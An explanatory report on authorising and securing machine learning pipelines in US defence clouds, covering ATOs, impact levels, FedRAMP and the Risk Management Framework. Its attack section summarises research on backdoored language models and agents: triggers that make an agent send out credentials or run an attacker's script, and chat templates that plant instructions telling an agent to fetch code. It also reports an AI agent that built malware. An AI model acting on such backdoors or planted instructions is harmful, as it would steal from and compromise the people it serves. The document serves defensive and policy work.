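# Building security and authorisation into machine learning pipelines in defence clouds

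## Machine learning pipelines, military clouds and permission to operate

In machine learning (ML), a program works out its own rules from examples. An ML pipeline is the largely automated sequence of steps that trains a model on those examples, then tests, deploys and monitors it. The model is a file of numbers used to turn an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label. Armed forces build many of these pipelines in clouds, which are shared or rented data centres, because training needs a lot of computing power in bursts. In the United States, every Department of Defense (DoD) system needs an authorisation to operate (ATO) before it can be used. An ATO is a senior official's formal decision that the system's security risk is acceptable.

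### From drone video to a working model

In an invented example, a programme office in the US Air Force wants a model that finds vehicles in drone video. It trains the model in a military cloud and retrains it every month to keep up with new terrain, weather and vehicles.

The office first collects footage from past flights and records where each clip came from. DoD (2025), in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, asks for documents on the origin and reliability of training data, partly because the sensitivity of the data helps determine how sensitive the finished system is. People then go through the frames, draw a box around each vehicle and label it as a car, a truck or a tank. This work is slow and dull but important, because the model learns to recognise a tank only from these labels.

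In training, a program shows the model a frame, compares the model's prediction with the human label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the next prediction is a little closer. It does this millions of times. The office then tests the model on footage it kept out of training, counting missed vehicles and false alarms. It also scans the surrounding software for known flaws. Under the DoD guide, once administrators have repaired a flaw in the underlying system, the data scientists must test the model again in case the repair changed how it runs.

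Packaging bundles the approved model with the software it needs, and deployment puts the bundle on the system where analysts use it. Teams then monitor the model for as long as it is in service. A model trained on summer footage may perform badly in snow. Engineers call this gradual loss of fit "drift", and they usually correct it by retraining the model on newer footage. Under the DoD guide, teams should set the conditions for retraining before the model goes into operation. In the drone example, the only condition is a scheduled date.

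In ordinary software, a person writes the behaviour as code. If a payroll program miscalculates overtime, an engineer can find the line responsible, change it, and compare the old and new versions. The drone model's behaviour depends on millions of weights learned in training, and reading them seldom tells an engineer whether the model will mistake a bus for a missile launcher. The office can leave the code unchanged from March to April and still field a model that behaves differently, because April's footage went into its training. Attackers can exploit this through data poisoning, which means altering the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Like other software, the model also has libraries with bugs and settings that people get wrong.

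### DevSecOps, containers and software factories

Developers used to finish a program, hand it to security reviewers, and then hand it to the people who ran it. DevSecOps combines development, security and operations into one continuous, automated process. It is the Pentagon's preferred method of delivering software, and the DoD guide extends it to developing models.

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline automates building and releasing software. When an engineer submits a change, the pipeline builds the program, runs tests and scans, and passes the change on towards release only if nothing fails. According to the Pentagon's cloud site, cloud.mil, a software factory may contain several pipelines, each with its own tools, scripts and environments, because different kinds of software need different ones. The kinds it lists include AI and ML software, web applications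 and embedded systems. In practice, a software factory also has a shared staff who keep the tools secure so that each team does not have to.

Factories deliver much of their software in containers. A container is a sealed package holding a program and everything it needs to run, so that it runs the same way on a laptop, in a test cloud and in a command post. The main benefit for the drone office is that it can put March's container back into service if April's model turns out worse. The DoD guide mentions this benefit but leaves teams free to deploy models in other ways.

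These practices are still changing. A Pentagon instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which includes procedures for software development that uses AI tools, took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

### Impact levels and FedRAMP

Where the office may train its model depends on the data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the Pentagon's security requirements for cloud computing, grades clouds by four impact levels (ILs), which are not numbered consecutively. The definitions below come from DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025).

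| Level | Data it may hold | Connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IL2 | Unclassified information outside the controlled category | The provider's own internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: sensitive, but below the threshold for classification | A Defense Department access point that guards the boundary |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | The same kind of guarded access point |
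| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Government-only clouds, either standalone or on Secret networks |

The drone office trains its models at IL5. Its footage is unclassified but sensitive, and its system directly supports military operations, which makes it a national security system. That designation separates IL5 from IL4, but whether a system qualifies can be disputed. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that commanders tend to see their own systems as critical, and that programmes often choose the higher level as a precaution because moving up midway is disruptive.

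The impact level restricts everyday work on the pipeline. The office cannot let a contractor copy the footage to an IL2 cloud for labelling, even if that would be cheaper. Labellers who use the IL5 system must be US citizens, nationals or "US persons" (a legal category that includes permanent residents) unless policy and the responsible official allow foreign staff. DISA makes no such exception for administrators. The office, not the cloud company, is also meant to control the keys that encrypt the stored data.

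The Pentagon's assessment of commercial clouds builds on a civilian scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use the results. Under the DoD guide, a FedRAMP authorisation is enough for IL2. For IL4 the provider must meet additional controls, known as FedRAMP+. (A control is a specific safeguard, such as a limit on failed log-ins.) DISA requires at least FedRAMP's Moderate level for ordinary systems and its High level for national security systems, so a cloud for the drone office has to start from High. A provider that passes receives a provisional authorisation from DISA for a stated impact level.

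The civilian terms changed on 4 July 2026, when FedRAMP began issuing "certifications" instead of "authorizations" and replaced Low, Moderate and High with classes. Mondaq's *Leveling Up* maps Class B to Low, C to Moderate and D to High, while Class A is a new entry tier. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says the change was made because far too many people mistook a FedRAMP authorisation for a blanket acceptance of risk across the whole government. An agency still has to grant its own ATO. The Pentagon's cloud guide predates the change and uses the old terms, as does its current release if it came out in December 2025, the date given in Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*.

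FedRAMP is also replacing its older route, Rev5, with a more automated one, 20x, and will take no new Rev5 applicants after 11 June 2027. Will (2026) reported in November, in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, that the AI company Perplexity was the first to win a full Class C certification through 20x.

Control inheritance lets a programme count as its own any safeguard that assessors have already checked in the underlying cloud or platform. The drone office does not have to prove that the data centre is physically secure. If it builds on a shared platform such as the Air Force's Platform One, which in turn inherits from the cloud beneath it, it may not have to prove much about firewalls, log-in services or patching either. Carroll puts the inherited share at more than 80 per cent of the required controls for applications designed to run on such a platform.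 That figure fits ordinary applications better than ML, because nobody upstream has checked the office's labels, training runs or weights, and the military customer stays responsible for its own data in every kind of cloud. DISA notes that the customer also inherits any risk the provider failed to remove.

### The Risk Management Framework, step by step

A system that runs in an authorised cloud still needs its own authorisation, although Carroll says programme managers and contractors commonly assume otherwise. The government approves a particular system, with its people and procedures, for a particular mission. It does so through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology developed so that agencies could comply with federal information-security law.

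The two people who matter most are the programme manager and the authorising official (AO). The programme manager has to deliver a working capability within a budget and a schedule, and in a cloud project is usually also the "mission owner", who picks the cloud service and must obtain the ATO. The AO is a senior government official, often a general or a civilian of similar rank, who accepts or refuses the risk. The programme manager answers to the acquisition chief and the AO to the chief information officer. This separation is meant to keep cost and schedule concerns from overriding security, but it also means that the AO is not accountable for delays, nor the programme manager for accepting the risk of a breach.

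The framework has seven steps. In the first, "prepare", the organisation sets its rules, templates and risk tolerance, and the programme manager finds an AO whose delegated authority covers the mission. The drone office might reasonably approach either the AO for aircraft or the AO for the unit that will use the video.

To categorise the system, the programme manager and the data owners judge how much harm would follow if the information leaked, someone altered it, or it became unavailable. For a model that picks out vehicles, tampering may well be a bigger worry than leaks. This assessment also determines the impact level.

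Next the programme selects its controls from the standard catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. The catalogue holds more than 1,000 controls, of which several hundred apply to a typical military system. The programme can tailor the list, but it must record each departure in its security plan so that the AO can see it. Contractors do most of the implementation. They configure the encryption and access rules, write the policies that staff will follow, and upload proof of both.

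Assessors, who may be the AO's own staff or an independent firm, then check whether the safeguards exist and work. They read documents, interview engineers and inspect settings, and add their findings to the body of evidence, which is the set of scans, tests, plans and records used to make the decision. For the drone model, the DoD guide would add the model's source, training background and test results. The model goes through a lighter process called Assess Only instead of getting its own ATO, and its evidence is added to the file of the system that hosts it.

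Only the AO can carry out the sixth step, authorise. Contractors may assess risk for the government, but only a government official can accept it. The AO signs a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable for this system and this mission for up to three years. The AO can also refuse, or grant an ATO with conditions and a plan of action that lists the known weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. Under the DoD guide, AOs are not responsible for how well a model performs, though performance figures should inform their view of the risk.

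Monitoring is the last step and is supposed to continue for the life of the system. The programme's staff and the security teams track changes, watch for attacks and report to the AO, with a review of the controls at least once a year.

The Pentagon is reorganising this work into five phases, under a scheme it announced in September 2025. The accompanying chart, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, places the first three of the seven steps under design, then one each under build, test, onboard and operations. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in 2026 that an overhaul of the RMF and the ATO process was under way, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. For now, programmes must still complete the seven steps.

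### One approval, three dozen models

Carroll quotes Katie Arrington, who was acting chief information officer before Davies, comparing an ATO to "a snapshot in time". She was criticising how ATOs work for software in general, where each patch leaves the authorisation slightly more out of date. Continuous authorisation (cATO) is meant to address this, though the DoD guide left the criteria for AI systems to later work.

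Retraining makes this harder. Suppose the AO signs for the drone system in January, for the full three years. The file describes the footage January's model learned from, the scans it passed and the vehicles it missed. By the time the ATO expires, the office will have fielded about three dozen models. Most of what the assessors checked may still hold, because the cloud, the containers and the list of users may hardly have changed, but the weights, which decide what counts as a tank, will have changed every month. Taking each new model back through all seven steps would make monthly retraining impossible, but if the office takes none of them back, the AO accepts the risk of a model for which the file contains no evidence.

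## How machine learning pipelines are attacked

The drone office takes in new footage, new labels and often new software every month, and an attacker could exploit any of these deliveries. Someone who wants the model to overlook tanks could tamper with the training data, alter the finished weights in storage, plant malicious code in a model or software package that the office downloads, or log in to the training platform with a stolen password. Criminals have repeatedly published malicious models, but most of what researchers know about poisoned training data comes from their own experiments.

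### What poisoned data can do

The crudest kind of data poisoning makes a model worse at everything. If enough of the office's labels are wrong, the model confuses cars, trucks and tanks, and the test on held-back footage should show it, provided that footage is clean. A targeted error is harder to spot. Suppose a labeller paid by an adversary marks every picture of one type of missile launcher as a lorry. The model learns that mistake but otherwise changes little, so its average score hardly moves.

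A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an attacker could add a small pattern to some training pictures of tanks and label those tanks as cars. The model learns to associate the pattern with cars, so when an enemy crew paints it on a turret months later, the model labels the tank as a car. The office's tests would miss this because no vehicle in its test footage carries the pattern.

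### How much poison an attack needs

Researchers long described poisoning attacks by the share of the training data an attacker must poison. If an attack needs 0.01 per cent of the pictures, it takes 100 pictures in a set of one million and 100,000 in a set of one billion, so collecting more data makes the attacker's job harder. But if the attack needs a fixed count of 100 pictures, the larger set is no safer, and may be less safe because it probably draws on more sources that an attacker could reach.

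*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly fixed as models and their training sets grow. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise, although the largest had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

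The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

The threshold of 250 was for gibberish, a crude behaviour, and does not apply generally. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model that runs commands on a computer to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the date reached 2026. Over 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they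 made up 49 per cent of the data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first and largest stage of training, put the models through several clean later stages, and tested whether the finished agent would download and run an attacker's script. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, their 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for about 92 per cent of the test prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the average was 10.5 per cent.

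Cutting the number of poisoned documents for the rare trigger 200-fold, to 2,500, reduced the attack's success rate from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent, with a single run at each level. The original number must therefore have been roughly half a million. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. It does suggest that 250 documents would achieve very little with this behaviour and trigger.

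Adding clean data can make a poisoning attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on data that included 500 poisoned images, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and were labelled 7. When the team put the patch on other digits, the classifier labelled 9.8 per cent of them as 7. Training with an additional 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, without the patch, raised the figure to 60.5 per cent.

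The team's proposed explanation is that the digit's shape and the patch always appeared together in the poisoned pictures, so training on those alone did not single out the patch as the sign of a 7. With clean pictures added, the model could learn that the shape alone did not mean 7, which left the patch. The team found similar effects in language models. An office that inspects each delivery of footage separately could therefore miss an attack, because a poisoned batch could look nearly harmless in isolation and become dangerous once it is combined with next month's clean footage. Drone video may not behave like handwritten digits, but the result undermines the idea that dilution is a defence.

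### How poison gets into the data

Most early experiments assumed that the attacker could alter the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could do so. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When one of the domain names expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures from it. The team calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the LAION-400M dataset, about 40,000 pictures, for $60.

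Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of an image dataset. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made a model trained on it misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. Wikipedia had a different weakness because it publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. An attacker could edit an article just before the snapshot reached it, and the snapshot would keep the false text even if a volunteer removed it from the live page minutes later. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had bought domains to poison image datasets and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets they had examined adopted integrity checks.

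*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an attacker is to get text into training data by posting comments on other people's websites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of the pages sampled from a large public crawl of the web. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers use to discard poor text. Multiplied together, these figures give each attempt about a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million, which is feasible with automated posting.

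The drone office is less exposed to this than a company training a chatbot, because its footage comes from its own aircraft. But teams usually take a model that somebody else trained on public pictures and fine-tune it on their own, so the office could inherit a backdoor even if its own footage is clean. Fine-tuning such models is now spreading to military applications, according to *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO.

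### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor in a borrowed model matters only if it survives the office's own training, and experiments disagree on whether it does. Hu and colleagues' backdoor with the file-path trigger survived every stage of clean training almost unchanged. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training gradually weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, but they did not test the full sequence of later training that a commercial model goes through.

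In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 per cent of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. A clean round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, then disabled it. By contrast, *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found that ordinary training by reward strengthened backdoors that had almost never fired before.

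Larger models are not reliably safer or more vulnerable. The file-path attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues, who poisoned models to favour one company over another, found that larger models lost more of this bias during clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it, while one ten times the size kept under 15 per cent. The studies differed in the hidden behaviours they tested and in the later training, which probably explains much of the disagreement. For now, the office cannot count on monthly retraining to remove hidden behaviours from a model it has borrowed.

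### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

All but one of the large experiments on counts used language models, which are a different kind of model from vehicle detectors. Liezenga and colleagues attacked a vehicle detector. They collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a small patch to some of the training pictures, and changed the labels so that the detector would learn to associate the patch with military trucks.

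| Share of training pictures poisoned | How often the patch produced the wrong label |
| --- | --- |
| 20 per cent | 5 to 10 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 17 to 39 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 35 to 52 per cent |

The ranges cover different patch sizes and, in the lower two rows, two detectors. The results are poor from an attacker's point of view. With 40 per cent of the pictures poisoned, the detectors' score on clean pictures fell from about 95 to between 62 and 77 out of 100, so any office that tests its models would notice something wrong. The detectors also mislabelled many pictures that had no patch, often at a similar rate, which suggests that the wrong training labels caused much of the mislabelling and the patch caused little of it.

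These results fit two explanations about equally well: the older view that an attacker needs to poison a large share of the training data, and a fixed requirement of several hundred pictures. The dataset is so small that 20 per cent of its training pictures is fewer than 300 and 40 per cent is fewer than 600. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) also set the amount of poisoned data as a share, putting a white square on 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the images used to train its classifiers. Testing which explanation is right would require varying the numbers of poisoned and clean pictures separately in a much larger military dataset, and such datasets are scarce outside classified networks.

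### Tampering with stored weights

An attacker who can write to the office's storage can tamper with the finished model without touching the original training data. The attacker can copy the model, train the copy briefly on poisoned examples and put it back under the same name, or change some of the weights directly. This can do the same harm as poisoning the original data, but the attacker can check that the backdoor works before planting it, and the records of the original training run will look normal.

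Accuracy tests offer little protection against poisoned models. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues built scored 58.5 per cent on a set of general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean version. MITRE ATLAS (2026), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists manipulated models among the things intruders leave behind to keep access to a network. A backdoor in a model can keep working after the security team has changed every password.

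### Model files that run code

Opening a model can be as risky as running a program. Pickle, a storage format of the Python programming language, saves instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer follows them when it loads the file. An attacker can add their own instructions. Safer formats hold only numbers and descriptions of them, but models often come with extra Python files, which common loading tools will run if the user permits it. The malicious code then has the same access as the user, which in the drone office could include the footage and the keys to the training platform.

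Attackers have published malicious models several times in 2026, mostly on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. On 24 November a new account uploaded a fake Llama model there whose files contained a program for stealing credentials and no weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), citing research by the security company JFrog, reports that an AI agent built the malware, which ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

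A month earlier, Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, described many fake versions of Qwen2, a popular Chinese model, that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

The most thorough count comes from *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), for which Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. GGUF is a file format for running language models on one's own computer. Each file contains the model's weights and a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text that the model reads. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models from two publishers, with 2,428 downloads in total. The title counts each download as a victim, although one person can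 download a file several times and never open it.

The publisher known as Mir2k hid a program for remotely controlling Windows computers at the end of the file, after the weights, in a section that loading software does not read. The program was harmless until the publisher rewrote the template so that the model began its answers with a command for the user to run, which unpacked the program. The other publisher's template inserted a false instruction when a trigger phrase appeared, telling an AI agent to fetch and run a script. In both campaigns the malicious part was outside the weights, and someone who tested only the model's answers before the template changed would have found nothing wrong.

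Attackers also target the repository and its tools. In June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that let malicious models run code. In July, Hugging Face confirmed that someone had used an AI agent to attack the company itself (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*).

### Compromised software packages

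A pipeline also depends on a long chain of software packages, most of them written by people the office doesn't know. An attacker can break into the account or build system of a genuine package and release a malicious update, or publish a fake with a similar name that someone might install by mistake. Either way, the malicious code runs with the pipeline's permissions, so it can read the footage, copy passwords or change labels on their way into training. The office's scan for known flaws will miss the bad version in the first hours because nobody has yet added it to the list.

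ML developers have faced both kinds. In December 2024 attackers slipped a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, a library that many teams use to train YOLO object detectors, the family of models that Liezenga and colleagues attacked in their laboratory. Early in 2025 the security company Positive Technologies found two packages on Python's public index that were disguised as tools for the Chinese model DeepSeek and stole data from the computers they were installed on. The Ultralytics case should worry the drone office more, because the same access would have let the attackers tamper with every detector trained with the library, which would have been harder to notice than a miner slowing the computer down.

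### Stolen credentials on training platforms

An attacker with a valid login can skip most of these techniques. An ML platform keeps the data, training jobs and finished models in one place, and an intruder can use whatever the stolen account can access. Hawkins and Thompson studied this for X-Force Red, an IBM team that simulates attacks for clients, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (2024). *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on MLOps (the building and running of ML models), says Hawkins and Thompson showed that an adversary with valid credentials could poison training data and steal data and models on widely used platforms, naming Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML. The intruder could also reach the large stores of company data connected to these platforms.

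Credentials are sometimes easy to find. IBM describes an earlier discovery by Nitesh Surana, published by the security company Trend Micro, that some Azure Machine Learning resources had been recording credentials in readable text. A newer route is the fake Llama model of November 2026, which was made solely to collect keys from people who load models as part of their job. In the follow-up article *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins calls training the most critical phase of the process.

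The boundary around an IL5 cloud offers limited protection once an attacker controls a data scientist's account, because starting a training run or replacing a file of labels looks like normal work. Stealing a model also makes later attacks easier, because the thief can study the weights at leisure.

### Evasion

Evasion attacks target the finished model in use, not the pipeline. The attacker changes what the model sees, for instance with a camouflage pattern designed to make the detector read a tank as a bush. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes poisoning, which corrupts training, from evasion, which feeds misleading inputs to a model already in service. A painted pattern can be used in either attack. It can trigger a backdoor that someone trained into the model, or exploit a weakness that the model already had. Securing the pipeline does not remove such weaknesses,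 but it can stop an attacker from obtaining the model's weights and using them to find weaknesses.

### Real incidents and laboratory results

There is solid evidence that malicious model files and packages have reached the public, but the evidence for data poisoning attacks is weaker. *Data poisoning*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, says the threat is no longer theoretical. It cites malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top-trending repository on Hugging Face, which was a real incident but did not involve poisoned training data. It also cites a medical study, but that was an experiment in which the researchers did the poisoning themselves. The page says that none of the surveys it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens.

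MITRE's ATLAS catalogue grades each attack technique. The lowest grade, "Feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The higher grades are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". The first release with these grades, in 2025, held 33 case studies. MITRE (2026) says that one project has since helped to add over 45 techniques and more than 20 case studies. EC-Council, a training company, puts the total at 57.

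Not every case in that total is a crime, however. One contributed by Trend Micro, the first in the catalogue to follow an attack through cloud and container systems, describes how a supply-chain compromise could poison a model's development pipeline. The company says the case is based on a real-world scenario, and it is useful for planning a defence, but it does not show that anyone has fielded a poisoned model as a result.

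None of the incidents described above involved a defence pipeline, and the military vehicle detector was a laboratory exercise on public pictures. This is only weak evidence that defence pipelines have not been attacked, because poisoning is designed to go unnoticed and an armed force that found a backdoor in a targeting model would have good reason to classify the discovery.

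## First view: existing authorisation rules can cover AI

Most real incidents so far were conventional break-ins, in which criminals used malicious packages, booby-trapped files and leaked passwords. Security staff dealt with these methods long before anyone trained a model in a military cloud, which is a good reason to doubt that AI needs its own approval system. On this view, a model is one more component of a computer system, and the RMF already covers computer systems.

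The Pentagon's chief information officer takes this position in the AI tailoring guide, which applies the ordinary RMF to AI systems and advises on tailoring the controls. DoD issued the second version in July 2025, a year after the first. Its main addition was a list of controls for assessing models.

That advice is not binding. DoD calls it "tailoring guidance and best practices", and each military service or agency may meet the underlying requirements in its own way. An ATO is compulsory, but that requirement comes from older policy. The guide was still in the chief information officer's library in July 2026, under the department's new initials, DoW (Department of War). DoD's AI office also refers teams to the ordinary RMF instruction and to general guides on ATOs.

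### Why one process might be enough

A model needs a computer to run. Its weights sit in storage, people reach them through accounts, and its labels travel over a network. Existing controls cover all of these, and the Pentagon already employs people who know how to check those controls. *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same argument for the whole government, saying that agencies can manage the risks of AI with the SP 800-53 catalogue, "using methods similar to those required for any type of software".

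A single process also keeps one person answerable. Suppose a separate AI board approved models while the AO approved only the cloud. If malicious code in a model file stole the cloud's encryption keys, the board and the AO could each blame the other for missing it. Under the RMF, the AO reviews the evidence on the model and the cloud together and accepts responsibility for the combined risk. Congress seems less convinced that general rules are enough, since the 2026 defence act has separate sections on AI security.

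### The model and the infrastructure layer

DoD divides an AI system into two parts. The infrastructure layer is the hosting environment, including computers, storage, network and managed services. The model is an algorithm together with its data. The infrastructure layer needs an ATO, while the model goes through Assess Only, a route that DoD already had for technology below the level of a complete system. In the version for models, "Assess and Incorporate", a security team checks the model against selected controls before the model's evidence is added to the host system's package. Adding a model to an approved system therefore doesn't usually require a new ATO.

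The drone office needs one authorised environment for training and another for operations, and the evidence is transferred with the model from the first to the second. The same division applies to local servers, hybrid clouds and even weapons. The weapon goes through the full RMF and its model goes through Assess Only. A small device in the field may itself have gone through Assess Only as part of a larger system, in which case the evidence for both the model and the device goes into the larger system's package.

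DoD compares the infrastructure layer to a security wrapper. The model can inherit protections from it, such as access limits and attack monitoring. The wrapper can also stop a malicious model file from opening a network connection. It can't detect wrong labels, though, so if the model labels a tank as a car, the wrapper will still deliver that answer.

### Taking the drone model through Assess Only

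Categorisation has to cover what the model produces as well as what goes into it. DoD recommends that teams review a system's outputs at least at every re-authorisation, in case they belong in a more sensitive category. Each of the drone office's frames is unclassified. But six months of detections plotted on a map could show where the Air Force has been looking and what it can recognise, and officials might classify that map as Secret. The office would then need an IL6 cloud to hold it.

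DoD names seven groups who should take part in developing a model. Data scientists and engineers prepare the footage and remove personal details where necessary. Privacy officers assess how the use of the data affects people and whether the dataset follows department rules, which would matter if the training flights passed over American towns. Lawyers advise on contracts and data-sharing agreements, such as one with a labelling contractor. Cybersecurity teams check storage and access. The owners of the project and its data decide who may use what, and the model's developers are responsible for following good security practice. The last group is end users and "data subjects", who must obey the law and department policy when they collect and use data. It is unclear how a data subject, such as a lorry driver filmed from a drone, could do much to meet this requirement.

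The evidence should include a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the packages in the software. If a developer announces that last week's release of an image library was malicious, the office can search the list to find out quickly whether the software is affected. Footage and labels are not software packages, so DoD asks separately for the model's source and training background.

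DoD also wants teams to assess the algorithm and data against several kinds of control, such as SI-7, which covers the integrity of software and information. The office could meet it by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights when training ends and again before deployment. The fingerprints will differ if even one weight has changed in between, so the check would reveal that an attacker had swapped the file in storage. It would not detect poisoned footage, because the model would already be corrupted when the office took the first fingerprint.

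SA-11(1) calls for static code analysis, in which a tool reads a program without running it and flags dangerous patterns. The tool can inspect the office's training scripts and any Python files that came with a borrowed model, but the weights contain no readable code.

The guide's example of a supply-chain control, SR-8, is an odd choice. SR-8, "Notification Agreements", covers agreements under which suppliers report problems such as a compromise. A contractor can sign one, but nobody signs one for a free model from a public website. Provenance, the record of where a component came from and who has handled it, is a separate control, SR-4, which DoD lists for the design and acquisition stage.

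Under AU-6, staff review the system's logs, and under SI-4 they monitor the system for attacks. The logs could show that one labeller's account changed 4,000 labels on a Sunday night. Once the model is in service, DoD wants monitoring to catch departures from the model's trained behaviour and floods of junk inputs, including those an attacker sends just to make monitoring expensive. An AO may accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored if they justify it in writing, but a programme that wants continuous authorisation (cATO) has to monitor its system.

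The office then adds its scans and results on the held-back footage to the package. An assessor reviews everything and the AO decides. ExecutiveGov reports that test results also feed into ATO decisions under Pentagon guidance on cyber testing, so AI is not a special case here.

Suppose one serious flaw remains, in an image library whose developers haven't released a fix. If the AO grants the ATO anyway, the plan of action must include the reasons for the decision and the remaining risk. If the package contains too little evidence, DoD policy calls for a limited ATO with conditions. A plan of action suits the library flaw because someone has found it and can set a date for fixing it, but the plan can't include a backdoor that nobody has found.

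### How much evidence is enough

The guide gives the AO no threshold to apply. DoD writes that there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" on which cybersecurity criteria are sufficient, and advises data scientists to ask the AO what each checkpoint must confirm before a model can move on. One AO might require a search for backdoors, while another might accept a clean scan and a good average score.

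Supporters of this view reply that tailoring needs judgement, because a fixed test would be too strict for a model that sorts orders for spare parts or too lax for one that picks out targets. AOs don't have a universal pass mark for ordinary software either. They weigh the known flaws against the mission. This is reasonable for systems that AOs understand well. An AO judging a payroll system can draw on decades of experience with such systems, but few are likely to have knowingly dealt with a poisoned model.

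Performance is a more awkward problem, because DoD does not hold AOs responsible for it. The guide leaves performance standards to other documents, mainly the Responsible AI Toolkit from the Pentagon's AI office. This division is easy for the payroll system, where the AO asks whether an intruder could change someone's pay and somebody else checks the calculations. But when the drone model misses a tank, the cause could be bad weather, too few training pictures or a backdoor, and the test result looks the same in each case. An AO who treats missed tanks as someone else's responsibility could overlook the only visible sign of an attack. DoD reduces this danger by including the test results in the AO's package, but does not say how bad a result should be before the AO refuses authorisation.

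### Matching threats to controls

Appendix B of the DoD guide develops in detail the claim that existing controls fit AI. Its tables group threats from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue by stage, from design to monitoring. For each stage, DoD lists controls and marks whether they apply to the infrastructure layer, the model or both.

The development stage faces four threats: poisoning, unauthorised access, bad configuration, and theft of training data to build a substitute model. DoD distinguishes three kinds of poisoning. An attacker can add new data, alter existing data or labels, or corrupt the learning process or the model.

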